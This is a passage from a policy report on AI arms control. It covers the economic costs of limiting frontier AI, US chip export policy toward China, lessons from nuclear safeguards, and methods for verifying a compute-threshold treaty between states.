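Chip suppliers would also lose from limits on AI. A few companies with high profit margins dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips, and some of the most important are abroad. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, was reporting record revenue in 2026, and American imports from Taiwan had recently overtaken those from China. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) explain in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that the boom pays off only if this trade continues, because each generation of equipment is cheaper and more powerful than the last, and only those who keep buying benefit. An American limit would therefore also hurt Taiwan, a partner that Washington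 wants to protect.

Within the United States, the places where AI infrastructure is being built have the most to lose. Knightley found that data centres and power generation were the only kinds of construction still growing. The Treasury would collect less tax on profits and capital gains, though it might also borrow at lower interest rates. Baker reports a common view that AI spending caused most of the past year's one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate on ten-year government debt, although he is not sure he agrees.

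All these groups would know what a limit cost them, and many could afford lobbyists, while the people it saved from an accident would never know. Before trusting an American promise, a rival government would have to judge whether the next president, or the president who made it, facing an election, would resist that pressure. It could already see signs that Washington favours the industry. Axios reports that the Trump administration has largely shielded many of the goods that data centres need from its broad tariffs. When the strong third-quarter figures came out, Trump told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well".

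American officials have a similar reason to doubt China. The Communist Party does not face competitive elections and can discipline Chinese companies more easily, but its plans set targets that depend on AI, and leaders who missed them would have to explain why.

A promise that requires a large sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity, which is why Anthropic's offer to slow down, which required none, revealed so little. A government that openly accepted these losses would show that it was sincere at the time. But the losses would recur every year, and its rival would have to keep guessing how long the government would accept them.

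### Adding profits to the example

The example below extends Coe and Vaynman's condition for a stable agreement, set out in the previous section, to show the effect of civilian income. The extension is original to this report, and its values are invented.

In the earlier example, with an arming cost k of 0.2 and a surplus S of 5, the required chance of detection, τ, was about 0.11. Suppose instead that forbidden AI work earns 0.2 per round, because the cheater can also use the resulting model in business. Then k is −0.2, and the temptation to cheat rises from 0.94 to 1.34. Suppose also that the two states give up 2 units of civilian benefit by keeping the deal, which cuts the surplus to 3.

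| Case | k | S | Required τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 0.2 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Cheating earns money | −0.2 | 5 | 0.20 |
| The deal forgoes civilian benefits | 0.2 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Both | −0.2 | 3 | 0.41 |

Together the two changes nearly quadruple the required chance of detection. Better surveillance can make up the difference only if S stays above about 1.41. Below that, the deal fails even if the watching state is certain to detect cheating, because the cheater gains more by breaking the agreement than it could lose if the agreement ended.

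Cheating would not necessarily make money, because a company cannot openly advertise a model that its government has promised not to build. It could use the model internally or sell it as a modest upgrade, but secrecy would reduce its profits.

### Did money loosen the controls on chips?

American policy on selling chips to China is a test of whether commercial interests can weaken a restriction that a government has justified on security grounds. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules. In 2025 it loosened them, allowing Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell China the H20, a weaker chip made to comply with the rules, in return for 15% of the revenue. After meeting Xi that autumn, Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more capable H200, and in January 2026 his administration began considering applications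 case by case.

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

There is good evidence of commercial pressure. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months before the rules changed, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The government also made money from the sales by charging a 25% tariff on the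 chips as they passed through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter to late October, so the tariff raised about $600 million if it applied to the full price.

A trade bargain explains the timing at least as well. China controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic goods, and in 2025 it restricted their export to put pressure on Washington. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that the H20 deal was a one-off product of the trade negotiations, and one of them saw the revenue share as an add-on. Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* reported that in the truce that autumn, Trump also suspended for a year a rule that had extended restrictions to more Chinese companies, and China halted its most sweeping mineral controls in return. On this account, the United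 States was protecting its manufacturers from a mineral shortage, an economic motive that has little to do with profits from AI.

Some officials may have thought the sales were safe. Gulf News' *Why US Nvidia’s chip sales to China is far more complicated* cites researchers who argued that the H200 lagged behind the chips used for the best models and that China already had many Nvidia processors. But Alex Stapp of the Institute for Progress called the decision a "massive own goal" because the H200 was so much better than the H20.

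None of these explanations fully fits what happened next. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was partly because Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips, withheld approval for large imports. By early November, that had left about 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China without saying why.

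Washington also tightened its own rules with the November measure on rented computing power, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a foreign data centre now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American buyers.

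The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), linked the new rule to the scandal around Huang, who had just resigned. If the Journal was right, the government changed course when the industry's best advocate lost his influence, rather than when the chips became more dangerous. That would strengthen the case that lobbying had shaped earlier policy. But Congress was also pressing the administration about smuggling, and we can't tell from one episode which of the two led to the rule.

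The episode shows that a security restriction can become something to trade within a few years. It is weaker evidence about arms control, because export controls hold back a rival and the United States broke no promise to China by relaxing them. China's leading AI companies wanted the chips, but their government refused them most of what Washington had approved. Governments can evidently overrule their companies when they see a strategic reason, though Beijing's reason here was to build a stronger industry of its own.

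### A limit on the frontier alone

States might give up far less than all this suggests if an agreement limited only frontier models. Businesses have barely adapted to the models they already have. To use one well, a company has to connect it to its own records, retrain staff and reorganise work, which Soto and colleagues describe as a costly adjustment that is hard to measure. Under a frontier limit, businesses could still do this work and should still become more productive as a result. The limit might even speed up adoption, since managers have less reason to postpone a project if next year's model will be no better.

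Existing models become cheaper to use as engineers improve chips and find more efficient ways to run them, so uses that are too expensive today would become worthwhile without any new frontier model. A pause would also let companies serve customers with the chips they now use for frontier training. This would help while computing equipment is scarce. According to Baker, American prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after years of falling.

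Much of the revenue that Carpinelli and colleagues describe would therefore remain, as would much of China's AI Plus plan, which sets targets for how widely people use AI. This is presumably why one draft treaty would keep existing AI in use. In the numerical example, if states gave up only 0.5 of the surplus under a frontier limit, and secret work only broke even because the cheater could not sell its results openly, the required τ would be about 0.19. That is less than half the 0.41 required when states give up more of the surplus.

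The main objection is that the most valuable uses of AI may be beyond existing models. Making a model cheaper does not help a laboratory with a problem the model cannot solve. Claude's rapid progress in Anthropic's model-training exercise came from better models, and making the old ones cheaper would not have matched it. Soto and colleagues also report that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months. If something similar happens in medicine, a pause would delay treatments, and some patients would die waiting for them.

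This objection is strong, but its strength depends on how long a limit lasts. A three-year pause would delay the gains from better models by roughly three years. That could be a very large loss, though a permanent ban would give up far more. Existing models can still contribute to research during the pause. The financial loss is harder to avoid, because investors have paid for future models as well as present ones, and falling share prices could make it harder to raise money even for ordinary data centres.

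Under a frontier-only limit, the progress that makes old models cheaper to run also makes forbidden ones cheaper to train. This creates a security problem because a cheater would need fewer chips each year.

Unrestrained AI development also has economic costs, which a government should subtract from what it expects to lose by limiting AI. The boom draws workers and money away from other construction and leaves the economy exposed if investors change their minds. Baker calls it a bubble. Carpinelli and colleagues see no drag on the economy yet, but warn that equipment needs replacing quickly while future demand is uncertain. Some workers are also losing out. Knightley cites a count in which employers blamed AI for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24% of the total, although companies may name AI partly to please investors. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI has affected young workers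 more through slower hiring than through layoffs.

A frontier limit would ease only some of these problems, since existing models can also replace workers. It is meant to prevent a disaster caused by a more capable system, and a growth forecast that leaves out that possibility does not count everything states could lose by racing. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a government that takes the danger seriously sees a larger S, which could offset the civilian benefits it gives up. A government that considers the danger remote sees mostly the lost benefits. A frontier-only deal would sacrifice fewer of these benefits, but it is possible only if each side can tell whether the other's data centres are serving customers or training a new model, and the same chips can do both.

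## Separating civilian from military use in nuclear energy and in AI

A treaty that limits a technology with civilian uses has to let those uses continue, so each side must be able to tell what the other is doing with it. This is easy with battleships, which do not look like cargo ships, but hard with data centres and with uranium enrichment plants, which can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Yet nearly every country has accepted limits on nuclear technology, while no treaty limits how capable an AI model can be. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) attributes such differences to two properties of a technology.

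### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's appearance, how far military and civilian versions share designs and factories, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly somebody could convert the civilian version. A treaty partner needs to see more when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

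When the victors of the First World War tried to disarm Germany, their inspectors had orders to separate machine tools built for armaments from ordinary ones. But many machines could do both jobs, and the firm Rheinmetall produced artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors had to keep coming back unannounced, which Germany tolerated because it had lost the war.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors learn that has nothing to do with the treaty. An inspector checking that a drone factory makes no armed drones may also learn how the country builds its other military drones and how its best commercial ones work. Inspectors would learn much less of this kind at an enrichment plant, because enrichment has few other uses.

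In Coe and Vaynman's condition for a stable agreement, low distinguishability reduces τ, the chance that a state's own surveillance detects cheating. Inspectors could raise that chance, but high integration makes them riskier to admit. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, where a treaty needs close inspection that is too risky for either side to allow.

Either property can change. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors at both before they would agree to freeze missile numbers, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. The United States could now tell them apart by satellite, so it dropped its demand for inspectors.

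Civilian and military uses were harder to separate in spacecraft, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was not a weapon. Three rounds of negotiation between 1978 and 1989 failed to produce a ban.

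### Evidence from 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on every technology that states have used as a weapon, or to carry one, since about 1760. They drew up the list from earlier studies, American government lists and the text of every arms-control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They then wrote a history of each technology, rated it high or low on each of the two properties, and looked at what agreements states had reached and what had obstructed agreement. Five of the 24 technologies changed so much over time that they counted each one twice, which makes 29 cases.

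| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970 and early spacecraft. States limited both. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States limited most of them, with restricted inspections or none. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases. States limited nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. | 5 cases (the dead zone): cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since 1970. The one agreement has no means of verification. |

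The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the exception in the dead zone. It shows that states can sign a treaty on such a technology, but not that they can verify compliance. Chemistry is also an awkward case, because armies have few uses for chemical weapons while the civilian chemical industry is widespread. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that wide civilian use alone does not rule out inspections, since it provides for them, though companies pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets.

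The results fit the theory but support it less strongly than 29 cases might suggest. Vaynman and Volpe make firm predictions for only two of the four groups, and those two contain seven cases in total. For the mixed groups they predict "modest" prospects, which both success and failure can fit. They count both the failed missile freeze of the 1960s and the successful treaties on nuclear technology as consistent with the theory. They also rated the technologies knowing how the negotiations had ended, and although they published their rating rules, the ratings still depend on judgement. Other causes are also hard to exclude. For example, few governments would give up motor vehicles even if they could verify a ban perfectly.

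AI is not among the 24 technologies, and the study's rules would exclude it. Vaynman and Volpe left out components, such as semiconductors, and technologies that improve other weapons, such as electricity. They did quickly rate some of these, and judged both semiconductors and high-performance computers to be widely used and hard to distinguish by military or civilian purpose. But they warned that including such cases would have made the theory look better than it is, because states have had little reason to limit them. Their conclusion about AI is therefore a prediction from a theory about weapons, and its value depends on whether the theory's reasoning applies to AI.

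### Forbidding an activity, whatever its purpose

Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to 3–5%, and a typical bomb needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce either, and enriching natural uranium to 4% takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. Reactors also create plutonium, which can be used in bombs once a chemical process called reprocessing has separated it from the used fuel.

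The first serious plan for separating civilian from military nuclear energy came from a committee that the US government set up in January 1946 under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. Its advisers, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They concluded that a ban on bombs would fail if it relied on inspectors alone, because as long as countries ran their own enrichment and plutonium plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the product.

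The Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore divided atomic energy into dangerous and safe activities. It classed mining uranium, enriching it, producing plutonium and researching atomic explosives as dangerous even for peaceful purposes, and proposed that an international authority take them over. Countries could keep the safe activities, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors. They could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would make unsuitable for bombs by mixing in other isotopes. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what it was for.

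The plan had a technical weakness, because denaturing works much less well than its advocates hoped, especially for plutonium. But its drafters rightly doubted that able people would spend their careers merely policing others, so they proposed that the international authority also do research and run plants. Recruiting inspectors for AI would be even harder. According to AMC Insights (2026), published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000–3 million.

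President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. In June 1946 he proposed that the controls take effect first and that the United States give up its bombs afterwards. Days later the Soviet Union proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months, with controls to follow.

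Each side feared going first. If the Soviet Union opened its territory first, the Americans would learn where its mines and laboratories were while the United States still had the only bombs. If the United States disarmed first, it would have to trust a closed country not to build bombs in secret. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed because Moscow would not accept it. A better sequence might not have saved it, since Stalin already had a bomb programme under way and may never have intended to stop.

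### Reactors in return for restraint

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed almost the opposite approach, which became known as Atoms for Peace. The United States would help other countries use nuclear energy rather than keep dangerous activities out of national hands, and those countries would promise to use the technology peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote the technology, would also check that nobody diverted it to military use.

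The policy gave countries a reason to accept inspection, but it also trained their engineers. American officials understood the risk. In a 1955 document that Vaynman and Volpe quote, Gerard Smith, who handled atomic energy at the State Department, expected many countries to produce large quantities of material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes". In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

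The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the exchange into a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear energy and provided for help with it. The five countries that had tested a weapon by 1967 agreed to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), all but ten states have committed by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and five of those ten are the weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

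The Non-Proliferation Treaty left enrichment and reprocessing legal. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, admitted that nobody could write a comprehensive definition of forbidden activities. The ban therefore covered only weapons, and inspectors had to watch everything that led up to them. Lilienthal's group had thought this arrangement unworkable.

In Vaynman and Volpe's account, states could accept such close inspection because nuclear technology is narrow. In 1967, West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage against its nuclear industry, but it did not suggest that they would learn anything about its tanks or aircraft. To ease such worries, President Johnson offered to put American civilian nuclear plants under inspection too. West Germany also stood to gain from inspections, which could show Moscow that it was not building a bomb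 and so reduce the risk of an attack.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The superpowers both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and pressed hesitant countries to sign. Many governments that signed did not want a bomb anyway. The five weapon states did not have to open their own military programmes to inspection, so the treaty is mainly evidence that narrow technology makes inspection tolerable for less powerful countries. It is weak evidence of whether two great powers would accept inspection from each other.

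### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Inspection under the treaty works much like an audit. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors count and weigh it, take samples, compare buildings with their declared designs, and leave seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved anything between visits. The IAEA calls this system safeguards.

Safeguards must define how much missing material matters and how soon inspectors should notice the loss. The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough to make one bomb, allowing for production losses. The agency's traditional targets are as follows.

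| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detecting a diversion | Estimated time to turn it into bomb components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month | About 1–3 weeks |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month | About 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 3 months | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year | 3–12 months |

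Some specialists think the quantities are too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less. The timing in the last two columns is a bigger problem. With ordinary reactor fuel, inspectors should notice a theft at about the time the thief has a bomb's components, or not long after. With separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the components could be ready before the inspectors' target date for detecting the theft. A country that legally holds these materials is close to breakout, a rapid move to a forbidden capability before others can respond.

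Large plants make the audit itself difficult. Inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

and the answer is never exactly zero, because measurements have errors. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the error is 1%, the figure the IAEA treats as normal for such plants. That is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the inspectors accept a false alarm one year in twenty, about 260 kg would have to go missing before the accounts gave them a 95% chance of noticing. That would be enough for more than thirty bombs. Cameras, seals and more frequent measurements have to fill the gap.

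At an enrichment plant, inspectors also have to protect commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe describe a 1965 plan by Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Inspectors would stay at the perimeter of the process buildings and measure the electricity and uranium going in and the enriched and leftover uranium coming out, so they would not need to see the machines.

These methods work only on plants the inspectors know about. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in the early 1990s, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and wider access in countries that accept it. Even the protocol covers only nuclear sites and does not allow spot checks of ordinary military bases.

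Some of these practices could apply to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could compare data centres with their declared designs to check for hidden rooms full of chips. But nuclear material accounting has no close equivalent in AI. Plutonium that leaves one place must be somewhere else, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place, and a chip looks the same after a month of forbidden work.

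### The plutonium economy that disappointed

After India's test, the United States tried to return to something like the Acheson–Lilienthal approach. Its diplomats wanted nuclear exporters to restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, even for civilian use. The exporters, who became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made their customers accept inspection, but according to Vaynman and Volpe, the United States could get the others to agree only to "restraint" in selling the most sensitive equipment. In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing in the United States, hoping other countries would follow.

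France, Britain, West Germany and Japan would not give up reprocessing when the United States asked them to. They had plans for a plutonium economy, in which fast breeder reactors would produce more plutonium than they consumed and make countries almost independent of imported uranium. Forecasts in the mid-1970s implied that uranium would run short by the end of the century. The Americans had their own uranium and plenty of coal, so giving up reprocessing would hurt them less than their allies. France and West Germany agreed only to stop exporting reprocessing plants. An international study involving dozens of countries ended in 1980 without endorsing the American position.

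The plutonium economy then mostly failed to develop. Nuclear power grew far more slowly than forecast, uranium stayed plentiful, and breeder reactors proved expensive and unreliable. France closed its largest breeder in the late 1990s. West Germany finished building one but never started it, and Japan abandoned its breeder in 2016 after it had barely run in two decades. Britain accumulated about 140 tonnes of civilian plutonium, or about 17,500 significant quantities, and decided in 2025 to convert it into a form suitable for disposal. Russia still operates breeders, and France recycles some plutonium in ordinary reactors, so the investment was not entirely wasted.

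Countries thus refused to give up a dangerous activity because they expected breeder reactors to bring benefits that mostly never came. They could not have known this in 1977, and AI differs in that customers already pay for it. But the benefits of the next generation of AI models are also a forecast, and governments will rely on that forecast when deciding whether to accept a limit on frontier AI. The dispute also shows that governments consider who is proposing a limit. If it burdens the leading country least, others will see it as a way for that country to stay ahead.

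### AI by its parts

The nuclear agreements treated uranium mines, reactors, separated plutonium and bombs differently, and the parts of AI also differ in how easily military use can be distinguished from civilian use. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), then at OpenAI, applies Vaynman and Volpe's framework to each stage of making and using a model. Hickey rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for compute, medium for software systems and high for military hardware.

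It is hard to tell from a chip whether its purpose is civilian or military, since the same processor can model the climate or a military campaign. Chips are also widely used, although the most advanced AI chips have a narrower market than semiconductors in general. But a state can count them. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced designs, and it has few customers. Hickey adds that weapons in the field usually need tough, reliable chips more than the fastest ones, though he accepts that armed forces could use commercial chips for intelligence analysis and weapons research.

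A large data centre is easy to see. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, commercial satellites can pick out its main halls, electrical substations, cooling towers and rows of backup generators. Their images do not show the chips, and are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Civilian and military uses are also highly integrated, because one site may hold the work of many unrelated customers.

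Nobody can tell a civilian training run from a military one, because training gives a model general skills. But a large training run differs from running a model for customers, and Hickey thinks its demands for power and cooling could reveal it. Later rounds of training use much less data and are harder to notice.

Model weights are the hardest part to control because a thief or a government can copy the file without removing the original. Further training can also adapt a civilian model to military work cheaply. Inspecting the data used for that training would reveal more about the model's purpose than inspecting the original training data, but a state hiding military work would be unlikely to hand over the data.

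Finished AI applications vary most in how easily military use can be told from civilian use. A missile with AI guidance is still recognisably a missile. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile-defence system that can intercept short- and medium-range missiles but not longer-range ones, so deploying it can show which threat the United States has in mind. Observers can't infer a purpose in this way from software that only reads and writes text.

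### Dead zone or visible industry?

Vaynman and Volpe return to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They place it firmly in the dead zone and expect that armed forces could convert some civilian systems in hours instead of months. They think checking the most general models would require access to algorithms, training data and plans for the models' use, which would expose military and commercial secrets far beyond what the treaty covers. They therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Katzke and Futerman also conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they rely on the same framework, so their conclusion is not independent evidence.

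The opposing view starts from compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sets out three arguments for starting there: frontier AI requires huge amounts of compute, large clusters are detectable, and governments can withhold physical chips in a way they cannot withhold data or algorithms. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, which considers civilian and military AI inseparable, still rates large-scale compute as partly observable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places big training clusters "uneasily between" missile silos and biotechnology, because they are industrial sites with a concentrated supply chain, but a single cluster may serve commercial customers, scientists, intelligence agencies and the military.

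The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different kinds of treaty in mind. Vaynman and Volpe mainly ask whether an outsider can tell military AI from civilian AI, and for general-purpose models the answer is mostly no. A treaty that forbade everyone to train models beyond some level would avoid this problem, because it would restrict an activity regardless of its purpose, as Lilienthal's group proposed for enrichment. Inspectors would need to know only whether a forbidden training run had taken place.

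Limiting frontier training instead of military AI makes detection easier but does more economic harm. It would stop everyone's next model, including those of civilian companies that a limit on military AI would leave alone. Governments refused to accept this kind of economic harm to restrict plutonium in the 1970s. The risk of disclosure would also remain, because inspectors would still enter sites full of unrelated secrets. Daley notes that they could learn how fast a country can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks are.

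AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that countries exaggerate the risk of exposing secrets to inspectors. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to their records, and that governments audit chip makers to look for hidden projects. It says letting them in would give away less than it appears, because rival states can already steal much of what inspectors would see. This argument is somewhat convincing for companies with poor security, but weaker for laboratories that also do intelligence or military work. Inspectors would also have continuous access to nearly everything, whereas thieves get only fragments.

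Another solution is to make military AI easier to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could agree that weapons systems must run on distinct hardware or separate networks, or carry a digital mark that inspectors can check. Vaynman and Volpe point to missile silos, which made military rockets distinguishable from civilian ones, though governments built them for other reasons. But silos protected missiles from attack, so a government that left its missiles on open pads to make them look civilian in satellite images would have made them more vulnerable. A government gives up nothing by leaving a digital mark off a program. Separate hardware is more promising because it takes time and money to replace.

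The same idea could support a limit on frontier AI. Hickey cites researchers who expect chips designed for running models to differ recognisably from chips for training them. If that happens, a country could fill some data centres with hardware poorly suited to training and have less to explain about their purpose. The distinction may not last because, as Daley points out, models can now also gain abilities by using more computing power when they answer a question. A site that only runs models could therefore still add to a country's capability.

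Private ownership also distinguishes AI from the early nuclear programmes. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies are driving AI. A government that signs an AI treaty must therefore control firms whose interests differ from its own, and the secrets at risk belong partly to their shareholders. Private ownership also affects the pace of development. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write rules. Inspection procedures from the 1997 chemical weapons treaty still largely work, according to AMC Insights, but AI capabilities change every 6–24 months, so procedures for AI would need constant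 revision.

| | Nuclear energy | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian value** | About a tenth of the world's electricity, which other sources could replace at a cost | Already useful in many industries; forecasts of its future value differ enormously |
| **Breadth of use** | Electricity, medical and industrial isotopes, research and a few other uses | Potentially almost any work that people do on a computer |
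| **Physical trace** | Scarce radioactive material that inspectors can weigh, and specialised plants | Large data centres and countable chips, but weights that anyone can copy |
| **Speed of conversion** | Weeks from separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium; months from ordinary reactor fuel | Possibly hours to adapt an existing model; weeks or months to train a new frontier model |
| **Private ownership** | Governments led development and still own or closely license the plants | Companies lead development and own most of the leading models |

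## What can be checked today and what cannot

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without declaring the training run and letting inspectors monitor it. Inspectors would have to establish how many AI chips exist, where they are, what they are doing, and whether their findings match each country's declaration. The inspectors would not need to decide whether the model was civilian or military.

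An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of measurement, performs about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second in training if it runs at half its theoretical speed. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 25,000 chips about three months. Anyone hiding the run would also have to hide tens of megawatts of electricity use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND and four co-authors, divides the inspectors' task into four checks. They must confirm that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A cheater will look for the weakest check, so close monitoring of declared sites achieves little if a country can easily build undeclared ones.

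The RAND team proposes six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four checks, so the system could still work if one layer failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | A capable state could probably defeat the features in existing chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The most thorough version needs redesigned hardware |
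| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work | Measurements leave a margin of error, and the repeats need a secure site |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A violation might need only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States use agents, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

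Governments already know how to run whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence operations, and could use them at short notice. The RAND team expected a determined state to get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers had solved many problems. Little money was going into that work. The paper mentions $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure devices attached to chips, and an expected $2–10 million for hardware methods in 2025.

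### How many chips exist

AI chips are easier to count as they leave the factory than to find later. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. They would therefore track each chip from manufacture to destruction rather than rely on searching for secret data centres. Searching is harder because tens of thousands of data centres exist, only a small fraction hold AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites.

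Inspectors would add up the factories' production records, subtract the chips that owners had destroyed, and compare the result with the number they found at declared sites. A small percentage error could hide a lot of computing power. If the records covered ten million chips and were wrong by 1%, inspectors could lose track of 100,000 of them, four times as many as the forbidden run in the example requires.

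The records would be most useful for new chips. Manufacturers have already sold millions of chips, many of which have passed through server makers, distributors and resellers, and no central register shows who owns them now. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a statistical model built on the dozen or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. But if a tenth of those chips were as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under two months.

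The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, who may use them much of the time for ordinary business. China could declare them under a treaty, but it would be admitting that Chinese companies had obtained them in breach of American law. The United States would probably have to offer an amnesty to get a complete count.

China also makes its own AI chips, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Nvidia's sales records. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras, stock audits and interviews with factory staff. They think that for some years a state would struggle to build a secret factory for advanced chips, because so few companies supply the necessary machines. A more immediate worry is that a known factory could misreport its output, but inspectors could check its records against its purchases of materials and equipment.

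### Where the chips are

Inspectors could start with simple methods. Each country would declare its AI data centres, and inspectors would count the chips, check a random sample of serial numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone moved the chips. Inspectors could also use satellite images and electricity records to find suspicious sites, although a state that expected satellite surveillance would try to disguise its data centre.

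Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to prepare each method. Their estimates date from November 2024 and assume strong political support.

| Method | Estimated preparation time |
|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year |
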